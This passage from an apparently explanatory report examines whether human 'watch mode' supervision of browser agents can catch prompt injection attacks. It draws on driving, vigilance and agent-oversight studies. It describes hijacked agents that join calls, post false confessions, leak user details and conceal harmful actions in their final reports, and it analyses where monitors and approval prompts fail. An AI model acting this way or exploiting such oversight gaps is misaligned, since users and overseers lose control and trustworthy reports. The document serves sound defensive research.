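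Earlier alerts seem to help too. The NTSB cites NHTSA research in which prompting drivers after two seconds of disengagement kept them more attentive than waiting seven seconds. Alerts that used two senses, such as a light with a sound or a vibration, were better than single-sense alerts at getting drivers to regain control after an unexpected lane change.

But even a prompt alert may come too late to prevent the failure in progress. Tesla shortened the delay before the first warning after the Mountain View crash, but a driver at 90 mph could still travel a quarter of a mile in the 10 seconds the car allowed without torque on the steering wheel. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds. All four Tesla crashes that the NTSB had investigated by 2020 developed in less than 10 seconds, and NHTSA found that most crashes leave a driver less than three seconds to notice and respond.

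A check like this works mainly by keeping drivers in the habit of watching, so that they are already looking when something goes wrong. The same would apply to a browser agent that pauses after 30 seconds without user activity, because a harmful click may take only one second.

Drivers also have to tolerate the alerts. Victor and colleagues thought a stricter limit on glances away from the road would probably improve attention further, but wanted research on whether drivers would accept it. A driver who finds the reminders unbearable can usually turn the automation off and drive, which keeps someone in charge of the car. A browser user can instead switch to an agent that doesn't check for attention, which is less helpful because it doesn't ensure that anyone is supervising.

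### Where the driving comparison breaks down

Unlike a car, a browser agent can usually pause safely. When a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot's last resort was to stop in its lane, where other traffic might hit it and kill people. A carmaker therefore has good reason to give drivers plenty of warning before withdrawing assistance. A browser agent can stop between two clicks, so its developer could use a much stricter check for attention. An unnecessary pause can still let a ticket reservation expire or leave a bulk change to a mailbox half finished, but it is normally just an inconvenience.

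Users can also undo some web actions, including most of the errors in OpenAI's early trial of Operator, so they can limit the damage even if they notice late. The Mountain View driver had less than six seconds to react and could not reverse a collision. Driving experiments may therefore understate a browser user's chances of catching and correcting errors, at least for ordinary mistakes that remain visible and reversible.

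However, drivers have stronger reasons to pay attention than browser users do. The Mountain View driver held a licence and had no recorded violations. California law forbade him to hold and use a phone while driving, and the car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel every time he turned Autopilot on. He also risked his own life if he stopped paying attention. The Tempe operator was paid to watch. Browser users don't need a licence to supervise an agent, and a moment's inattention won't put them in physical danger.

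Drivers on ordinary roads also face no adversary. The fault at Mountain View recurred at the same place, so the driver could learn to expect it, and Volvo's trainers could warn participants about objects in the lane because they knew the car had trouble with them. A person attacking a browser agent can arrange what it encounters to exploit its weaknesses, and can make the harmful action look like part of the job, which makes it harder to recognize as a hazard than a garbage bag in the road.

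## Whether an attack can be seen and stopped in time

Detection and intervention, the last two steps of the chain, can fail even when the user sits in front of the agent's page and reads it closely, which is the most a watch mode could require. The user can react only to what appears on the screen, and must do so before the action becomes permanent.

### What the user could notice

Some attacks make an agent depart obviously from its task. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted text on a test website and gave several browser agents harmless jobs there, such as summarising a page. One agent joined a stranger's video call with the user's camera on. It also used a test Twitter account to post a confession to stealing money. A user could recognise either action as wrong just by knowing what they had asked for.

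Software is also most likely to catch these departures. Shapira and colleagues think an agent is likely to ask for approval before turning on a camera, even during an attack, because the action is clearly risky. In these cases, the watcher mostly duplicates a safeguard that already works fairly well.

A plausible extra step is harder to judge. In the same tests, Operator left the site for an unrelated news website because the planted text described the visit as helpful to the task. Agents follow links all the time, so to recognize a visit that doesn't belong, a user has to know what the job requires and how the website normally works, and people often delegate a job because they don't know those things.

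The agent's explanation can make an extra step seem reasonable. The agent that joined the video call displayed its reasoning beside the page, explaining that it would get a better summary. That reason wouldn't reassure many people about a camera, but it might reassure them about a visit to a second website.

Sometimes the agent takes the right kind of action but gets a detail wrong. The misdated medication reminder in OpenAI's Operator trial would have looked correct to anyone who didn't know the right date. In an example from *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model had to move "Editor" into a list of assigned roles, but it picked up the row above and assigned "Admin" instead. It later added "Editor" but never removed "Admin". A user checking for "Editor" would have found it in the right place and might have missed the extra role.

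Long strings of characters are even harder to check. OpenAI found that Operator almost always copied items such as bitcoin wallet addresses by reading them off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and made mistakes as a result. To catch one wrong character, the user would have to compare the two strings character by character.

When only the agent reads an attacker's instruction, the user has to catch the attack by its effects. *EIA* (2024), a study of attacks that steal personal details through web agents, points out that a watching user may spot odd gaps or other visual changes on a page. They are unlikely to notice a change that blends in or text in a part of the page they never scroll to. Knowing the task well doesn't help users find a hidden instruction, though it may help them recognise what the agent does next.

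After an attack, the agent may depart obviously from its task, take a plausible extra step or get a detail wrong, such as the address on an ordinary email. It may also carry on with its task as normal. The agent usually did so in the *EIA* experiments after giving away the user's details, so nothing later in the session would have alerted the user.

A user can watch an agent act and still not see what the action does. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log those addresses. If the address includes private information, the site's owner has it as soon as the agent opens the link, while the user sees a page load.

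### How long the sign stays in view

Recognising a problem helps only if there is still time to intervene. That time depends largely on what is on the screen while the model works out its next step.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two open-source agents on 39 computer tasks. Planning took half to three-quarters of the time, and most of the rest went to judging proposed actions or reviewing their results. Carrying out the actions took less than 2%. A watcher therefore sees a still screen for most of the session, interrupted by sudden changes.

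If the agent has typed a wrong address and is planning to click "send", the address stays in view for the whole planning step. If it is planning to open a link, the page looks normal until the click, and the user may have no time to stop it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a small model that used software tools instead of a browser. In 29% of the hijacked runs on banking tasks and 66% of those on messaging tasks, the model acted in the same step in which it read the planted text.

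Agents are generally slow, which helps the watcher. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, agents averaged between 14 and 72 seconds on small web tasks that a person completed in about two to five seconds. The person averaged 2.7 steps, and the fastest agent often needed no more than that, so each of its steps probably took around five seconds. On more complex tasks, *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. These times come from test software, and commercial products may be faster or slower.

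Abhyankar and colleagues also found that steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had a longer history to process. Mistakes late in a session may therefore stay on screen longer, at a time when the user has probably become worse at noticing them.

### Whether a glance comes in time

Suppose a sign of an attack, such as a wrong address in an email that the agent is about to send, is visible for 6 seconds before an irreversible action. If the user needs 2 seconds to read it and 2 more to press "stop", someone who never looks away has 2 seconds to spare. Allowing 2 seconds to press "stop" seems reasonable because drivers in a simulator took over a second just to start steering.

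Suppose the user looks at the page for 5 seconds in every 20, and the sign is equally likely to appear at any point in that cycle. The user sees it at least briefly if it appears during the 5-second look or up to 6 seconds before the next one. The chance of seeing it is therefore 11 in 20, or 55%.

A brief overlap may not leave time to read. For 2 seconds of reading, the sign must appear at least 2 seconds before the look ends, and the look must begin at least 2 seconds before the action. This removes 2 seconds at each end and leaves 7 of the 20, or 35%. If the user then needs 2 seconds to press "stop", the reading has to finish 2 seconds earlier, which leaves 5 of the 20, or 25%. In general,

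chance of stopping in time = (look + window − 2 × reading − stopping) ÷ cycle

where every quantity is in seconds. The reading has to fit within one look. If the window is shorter than the reading and stopping times combined, the chance is zero, and it can't rise above 100%.

| Change to the example | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| Sign visible for 3 seconds | 0% |
| Sign visible for 12 seconds | 55% |
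| Sign visible for 21 seconds | 100% |
| User looks for 10 seconds in every 20 | 50% |
| Agent holds the final step until the user responds | 100% |

Slowing the agent so that the sign stayed up for 12 seconds would help slightly more than having the user look for twice as long. But an extra 6 seconds on each of 30 steps would add three minutes to the work.

An approval prompt removes the time limit by holding the final step until the user responds. OpenAI uses this kind of hold against leaks. Its Safe Url safeguard is meant to detect when the assistant would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The product then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. The safeguard also covered page visits in Atlas.

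Making agents faster gives users less time to notice and stop an attack. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest saving time by grouping actions that don't need a fresh look at the screen, and one setup that Guan and colleagues tested already let the model issue up to four actions at once. If an agent types an address and clicks "send" in the same group, the user has almost no time to read the address. A developer could keep most of the speed gain by grouping everything except the final click.

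The 25% is too low in one respect, because it assumes that the user looks away on schedule even when something seems wrong. A user who kept looking could reach 35%. Movement on the page may also attract the user's eye at the right moment. But the calculation also assumes that the user looks at the right part of the page and recognises every problem. If they recognise only half, the 25% becomes 12.5%. These figures already allow for the time the user spends looking elsewhere, so multiplying them by the share of users who are attending, from the four-step chain, would count that time twice.

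### Undoing the harm afterwards

If the user can undo an action, the window for catching it stays open after the agent acts. For example, if an agent deletes a file that remains in a recycle bin for 30 days, a user who opens the file's original folder once a week has at least four chances to notice that the file is missing. The calculation is the same as for glances, but the user has days instead of seconds and doesn't need to have watched the agent.

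The user still has to discover the error, and the agent's closing message is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final response. A user who relied on that response would have missed every successful attack, and would have had to check the account itself to find the damage.

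Nobody can undo a disclosure. Deleting a forwarded email from the user's "sent" folder doesn't delete the stranger's copy. The user can make some leaked information less useful, for example by changing a password or replacing a bank card, but has no similar remedy for a client's medical letter.

A web page can send off what the agent types before anyone clicks "submit", so a user who waits to check the completed form may be too late to prevent the disclosure.

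This is a reason to concentrate supervision on the moments before information leaves the user's accounts. For a deleted file or a changed label, checking afterwards may work just as well and takes much less time. Watch mode instead required the user's presence on a covered email service whether the agent was reading messages or about to send one.

### What a watcher can still catch

A good argument for watch mode is that many real mistakes are visible and slow to take effect. Nobody is trying to hide them, and a wrong dish stays in the basket until checkout. In tests by Guan and colleagues, 55.8% of the failed runs they analysed ended with the agent repeating the same action. A user would notice that even from an occasional glance, though an agent stuck in a loop usually does little harm beyond wasting time.

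Some attacks are visible to the user. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests agents with malicious on-screen content, assumes that nobody is supervising the agent, but it acknowledges that in practice users may see the malicious emails, messages or pop-ups and intervene.

An attacker must also get past the other safeguards. OpenAI tested Operator's automatic monitor on 77 injection attempts from its own trials. The monitor missed one, which hadn't fooled the agent, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. But OpenAI had raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, after one of those trials turned up new attacks. The 99% therefore describes attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and a watcher might be most useful before OpenAI updates the monitor to catch new ones.

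People and software may miss the same attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of two injection detectors on 8,400 emails. The emails came in two versions that differed only in one clause, which claimed authority in one and was neutral in the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. A request that looks ordinary to a detector may well look ordinary to a person. However, a watcher has the advantage of knowing what they asked the agent to do, whereas these detectors examined only the email.

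Another hypothetical example shows how much this overlap could matter. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 80 would cause obvious departures and 20 would cause plausible extra steps. The other safeguards stop 95% of the obvious attacks and half of the plausible ones, leaving four obvious and ten plausible. A watcher who catches 90% of obvious problems and 20% of plausible ones would catch 76 of the original 100 without the other safeguards, but only between five and six of the remaining 14, or 40%.

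A developer who tested watchers on a typical mix of attacks would therefore overestimate how many attacks they stop in practice. A realistic estimate would require testing them on attacks that had already got past the other safeguards.

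## Studies of people supervising computer agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies using clocks, gauges, cockpits and cars. Since 2025, a few researchers have tested people who supervise computer agents, usually in small studies. One team modelled its experiment on Operator's watch mode.

### Supervising a recording of Operator

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, interface designs such as pre-ticked consent boxes that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on well-known shopping, social media and video services, and put one dark pattern in each.

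The researchers first had six agents do one task on each website without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopping to ask the user in the other five. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0, general-purpose models that the researchers connected to a browser, each fell for it in six.

In the second part, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and the web page in another. They could pause the recording at any point. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task as refusal.

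The table shows what Operator did by itself and how often people avoided each manipulation.

| Manipulation | Operator alone (one outcome) | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless steps, too many options, false urgency or shaming (four tasks) | Avoided all four | 100% in each | 100% in each |
| Misleading claims about what other people do | Avoided | 100% | 91% |
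| Layout that steers the user to one option | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Exaggerated scarcity or popularity | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Emotional language or images | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Repeated interruptions | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Option that leads somewhere unexpected | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
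| Box ticked in advance | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent than when working alone, but that count includes four ties in which everyone avoided the manipulation. Supervisors did better in ten tasks, and people working alone did better in two. On a simple average across the tasks, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising.

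About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a percentage by roughly nine points. Three of the differences in the table are no bigger than this. The gain on boxes ticked in advance, from 33% to 80%, is harder to attribute to one or two people's choices.

Judging watch mode's value requires a different comparison, between a supervised Operator and an unsupervised one. The study provides little evidence for this because it reports only one unsupervised outcome per task, and Operator avoided the manipulation every time. If the recordings resembled those runs, a participant could avoid the manipulation in 11 of the tasks by letting the recording play. The avoidance rate under supervision averaged 98% in those tasks. It averaged 54% in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask and somebody had to make a decision. The agent's own behavior therefore probably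 explains part of the result in the 14 tasks.

The study's results also don't distinguish good judgement from general wariness. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something they hadn't expected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation. Every website contained a dark pattern, so a participant who ended every task would have scored 100%, with no false alarms recorded.

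People said they had been unaware of a manipulation 66% of the time when they supervised an agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Yet they avoided more manipulations when supervising, which suggests that they set a low threshold for stopping and did not become better at recognising trouble. A low threshold is natural for someone using an agent for the first time, but a user who has had to restart a harmless task several times would probably raise it.

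Several participants looked only at what the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. Eight people described switching between the written plan and the web page, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something.

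The experiment mainly measures detection, one of the four steps in the chain. The researchers ensured presence by running the session over Zoom, and the interviews give some evidence about attention. Intervention was easy because participants could pause the recording and nothing irreversible would happen. With a live agent, the people who missed actions while reading the plan might also have missed the chance to stop those actions.

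### Finding errors after the agent has finished

A user who returns to a finished task has more time but must work out what happened from the agent's own record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this, with 12 people each, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the browser.

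In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. Ten of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes gave a wrong answer.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket was open in the browser beside the log and held only two.

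Eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, largely because it was slow. But they found the record tedious to go through when they came back. One said it was hard to return to a point they had missed.

In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A sensible plan is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can follow one and still read the wrong price.

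The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because a confident user has less reason to check again.

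These studies measure whether people detect errors. The last two measure only that, because participants saw the task after it had finished. People missed errors even when they could examine the record at their own pace, so the short time a wrong address stays on screen only partly explains why people miss it.

### Lapses that people recognise only later

Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* knew that they were looking for errors, but in ordinary use people have to decide for themselves when to look closely. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without properly evaluating it.

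Some participants had chosen to let their attention lapse. One called this a problem of discipline, because they knew perfectly well what was happening. Others realized only afterwards that their attention had lapsed. One participant, when busy, "might not even realize" it, and another noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Two described turning to something else while an agent worked, in one case YouTube.

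People could also be busy with the agent without evaluating what it did. One participant described long exchanges that consisted mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had failed. Operator's activity check would presumably have counted someone like this as present.

The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed it. The researchers recorded where people looked, their pulse, and their use of the mouse and keyboard.

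Participants readily identified defects that made a check fail, but they often missed silent ones and were highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, or tests that couldn't have exposed the defect. Others produced evidence of the defect and misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore measure attention and detection separately, which few other studies do. Their results suggest that a person can be present, look at the work and check it without finding the error. A prompt injection resembles the silent defect if the agent then finishes its task as normal. Programmers can write a better test, but someone watching an agent sort an inbox has no similar tool. The watcher may still know from the sender's name alone that something is wrong.

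Other interview studies also found that people supervise agents selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Some participants followed the agent closely as it worked, and 26.2% of respondents reported watching which files it read. They tended to watch less closely as their confidence in the agent grew. Some also found the agent's displayed reasoning hard to use, because it helps only people who can keep up with it.

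Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied browser agents in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They interviewed 14 users and analysed 221 Reddit posts about agents going wrong, for example by buying the wrong item or sending a message to the wrong place. Users responded by limiting what they asked for, running the agent on a separate system, or watching it and stepping in. Much of this work took considerable effort, and users also complained about agents that asked for too many confirmations.

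People watch browser agents even when the product doesn't require it, at least after a bad experience. Interviews can't establish how well people watch, because users can't report errors they never noticed. Zhang and colleagues also selected posts about failures, so their collection can't show how often agents fail or how often a watcher prevents a failure.

### When an attacker controls the agent

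*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing supervisors facing prompt injection. It studied 303 people, recruited online, whose AI assistants acted against their interests. Most of them used AI tools every day or frequently. Each worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without knowing that the study was about security.

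Attacks compromised every agent. In five tasks, the attack was a prompt injection, such as a hidden note in a CV that changed the ranking of candidates. In the email task, a malicious message led the agent to reply with private information and then delete the evidence. The other attacks tampered with the agent's memory or its tools.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% among people who had seen only a notice at the start, 20% among those who saw a small reminder beside every response, and 25% among those who were interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious.

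In the email task, interruption made less difference, raising the rate from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that alerts help most when the user can check the problem easily. A user can see in seconds that a cover letter has an odd format, but needs much longer to work out whether an email is genuine, so an alert may get their attention without helping them judge.

The difference between the warnings is uncertain, but most attacks went unnoticed under all of them. The paper's method section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and it doesn't explain why. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the lower percentages may be rates per task, not per person. Every task contained an attack, so some people who saw an alert may have answered "yes" because of the alert itself.

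Li and colleagues also report that technical experts did worse than other users, at 6.8% compared with 9.6% among those who saw only the opening notice. A gap that small could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no obvious protection.

This study measures detection, with some evidence about attention. Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice confirmed having seen it, and one participant said they were concentrating on solving the problem. The study doesn't measure intervention, because people who noticed something by the end of the session may not have noticed it in time to act. Participants also gave the agent work and examined what it returned, rather than following a pointer around a live web page. Someone watching the page might see the agent open a strange message, but would also have more harmless activity to look through.

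None of these studies had people watch a live browser agent while it obeyed a prompt injection. *VPI-Bench* provides material for such an experiment, including attacks that make agents email private files from the user's online storage or delete the user's messages. Researchers could show participants runs like these among many more clean ones, and record which attacks participants stopped and which harmless runs they interrupted.

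### Detection late in a session

The only data on how detection changes over a session with an agent come from approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

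The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The prompt waited for an answer, so a lack of time can't explain the misses. A tester who approved the command might have misjudged it or not read it at all, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

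This fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but the study measured it over prompts rather than minutes, and the testers were answering questions, whereas a watch-mode user would mostly be watching. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command. If testers who quickly approved everything got through more prompts before seeing it, the group that saw it late would include more careless testers, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

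Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the software would have allowed, compared with 137 (about 15%) of those it blocked. People were therefore less likely to catch the commands that the software missed, probably because the same commands were hard for both to recognise. This is evidence for the overlap assumed in the invented example of obvious and plausible attacks.

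Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this should, if anything, have made them more careful.

### What experienced users do

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

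A plausible explanation is that experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead let the agent work until they see a reason to step in. A new user who is asked to approve each command has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the command before it runs. More automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures may partly compare two kinds of user.

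Interruptions are a poor measure of safety. A user may interrupt to add a detail or change their mind, and the 9% figure counts these interruptions together with those that stop something harmful. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably had less to correct, but they may also have stopped noticing some errors.

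*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers finer measures of how people share a task with a web agent. They cover how often the user steps in, how far into the task this happens, how much of the work the user does, and whether the user hands control back. All four describe interventions that took place, so researchers would have to examine the sessions in which the user never stepped in to learn how many errors users missed.

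### Rare attacks over months of use

Participants in these experiments encountered problems far more often than a real user would. In the study by Tang and colleagues, each person supervised eight tasks, all of which contained a manipulation. At the estimated rate of one serious error in 200 Operator tasks, someone who gave the agent one task every working day would take more than six years to encounter eight serious errors. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so the detection rates from these experiments are probably too high for that user.

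Other features of the experiments affect the figures in the opposite direction. Participants used fictional names and addresses, or worked on code that wasn't theirs, and errors had no consequences for them. Someone supervising an agent in their own bank account may watch more closely. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Anthropic's experiment had the rarest problem, one command in a whole session, and a very low detection rate, but its testers also had little at stake.

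The experiments also avoided the fatigue that matters most for a long watch. Tang and colleagues varied the order of tasks so that tiredness and learning would not distort the comparison between conditions. Li and colleagues gave each person three tasks instead of nine because attention would have declined in a session of more than two hours. Both choices were sensible for the studies' questions, but the results don't show how detection changes with time spent watching a browser agent.

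The experiments also do not measure how watch mode would have affected whether people stayed present. Participants had agreed to take part, and usually a researcher or a payment kept them there. A user at home can walk away, as most people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do. To measure the effect of a presence check, a company would have to give it to some users and not to others, then compare how many harmful actions each group stopped.

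## Safeguards that ask less of sustained attention

Psychologists have tried several ways to help people who have to keep watching. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend many of them, including enforced breaks, task rotation and planted errors, to companies that build or use agents. They don't test these measures, so any estimate of the benefit has to come from experiments on other tasks.

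### Help for the watcher

The simplest aid is a shorter watch, since breaks restored detection in Mackworth's experiment and brief interruptions reduced the decline in a later one. A browser agent can pause while its user rests, so nothing goes unwatched during a break. Pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes would make the job about 10% longer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long or high-stakes work into shifts. That may suit a company whose agents process invoices, but someone whose agent is sorting their inbox has nobody to take the next shift, and may not want anyone else reading their mail.

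People also seem to monitor automation better after doing its job for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiments. Partway through, some participants took over the gauges from the software for ten minutes. After the software resumed, they caught more of its failures than before.

The browser equivalent would be an agent that leaves every tenth meeting request for its user to answer. The user would stay familiar with what a normal request looks like, but would have to do a tenth of the work they wanted to hand over. The benefit might also be smaller than in the simulator, where the software failed every few minutes, so participants could use their refreshed attention right away.

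Airport X-ray software adds pictures of weapons to the images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so making them more common should help. The tests also show when a screener has stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an agent's work for the same reason, and a missed error would lead to a break or retraining.

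The earlier signal-detection example illustrates the possible gain. A user with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 3 catches 16% of unwanted actions and stops about one ordinary action in 1,000. If planted errors lead that user to lower the threshold to 2, the user catches 50% of unwanted actions but also stops about 23 ordinary actions in 1,000.

Planted errors are hard to use in a live account, because the agent can't forward a confidential email to test whether its user is watching. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only the text of the permission prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. A browser agent could do the same with its approval prompts. To test someone watching a live page, however, it would have to display a false page, which might make the user doubt whether other pages were real.

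Eye tracking would at least show whether the user was looking at the page. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who received gaze reminders and better instructions looked at the road more, but many still hit the obstacle. A browser version would need to film users while they read their bank statements and medical letters, and a record of their gaze would show which ones they spent the most time on. Processing the video on the user's computer and deleting it immediately would reduce the privacy risk.

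Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people oversee an agent is a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also change their behavior to score well. Employees who knew their gaze was scored would learn to keep their eyes on the page, much as a watch-mode user learns to move the mouse.

Even with all these aids, the user still has to watch for most of the job. If three moments in ten minutes of work carry most of the risk, the user would do better to concentrate for 20 seconds at each and ignore the rest. Approval prompts allow roughly this.

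### What Operator's confirmation figures measure

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, deleting a calendar event or completing a purchase. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When a confirmation was needed, the model asked for one 92% of the time on average. The result doesn't show how often a user who read the question would have noticed that something was wrong.

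OpenAI gave no method for its estimate that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, and it described no trial with users. A simple way to check it is to treat the cut in risk as a product:

cut in risk = share of errors the agent asks about × share of those the user catches

If the agent asks the user about 92% of errors, the user must catch about 98% of those (0.90 ÷ 0.92) to cut total errors by 90%. The table applies other catch rates to the five serious errors that OpenAI found in 100 tasks before it added safeguards.

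| Share of errors the user catches | Cut in risk | Serious errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | One in 200 tasks |
| 75% | 69% | One in 65 tasks |
| 50% | 46% | One in 37 tasks |
| 13.6% | 13% | One in 23 tasks |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. A wrong email recipient may be easier to recognise than a dangerous command, so Operator's users could well have done better than the testers. But the estimate of one serious error in 200 tasks holds only if users read nearly every prompt and judge it correctly.

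OpenAI may have calculated risk differently, for example by giving more weight to the worst errors. The 92% may also be too high for this purpose, because it covers tasks that needed a confirmation, whether or not the agent had made an error. An agent that has misunderstood what a button does may fail to ask for confirmation.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests tend to approve them with less and less scrutiny, which is called approval fatigue. Software had a similar problem long before agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of permission screens and security warnings. Few people paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar small print. How well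 browser security warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so developers can reduce the problem.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them.

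Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, but only 3% of individual requests. People may find it easier to have an opinion about a plan, and some will reject a safe one because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap shows that the same users don't approve everything.

Many users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands automatically, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still receive, so it leaves out those silenced with "don't ask again".

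These figures come from programmers, who may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and Anthropic published them to support replacing the prompts. A browser agent that asks two questions during a food order won't tire its user as quickly, though one that asks before every click might. The developer could look for signs of fatigue without a camera. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same.

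### When asking more often catches less

If each request reduces the attention left for the next, an agent could make its user less safe by asking too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calculates where that might happen. Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. The agent sends actions that score at or above a threshold to a reviewer and carries out the rest without asking, so a lower threshold produces more requests.

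The reviewer is a formula. In each session,

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

except that reliability never rises above 1 or falls below 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, until the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions from the 65th request onward.

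The table shows how many dangerous actions got through at the safest setting, and how many got through when the agent asked about everything.

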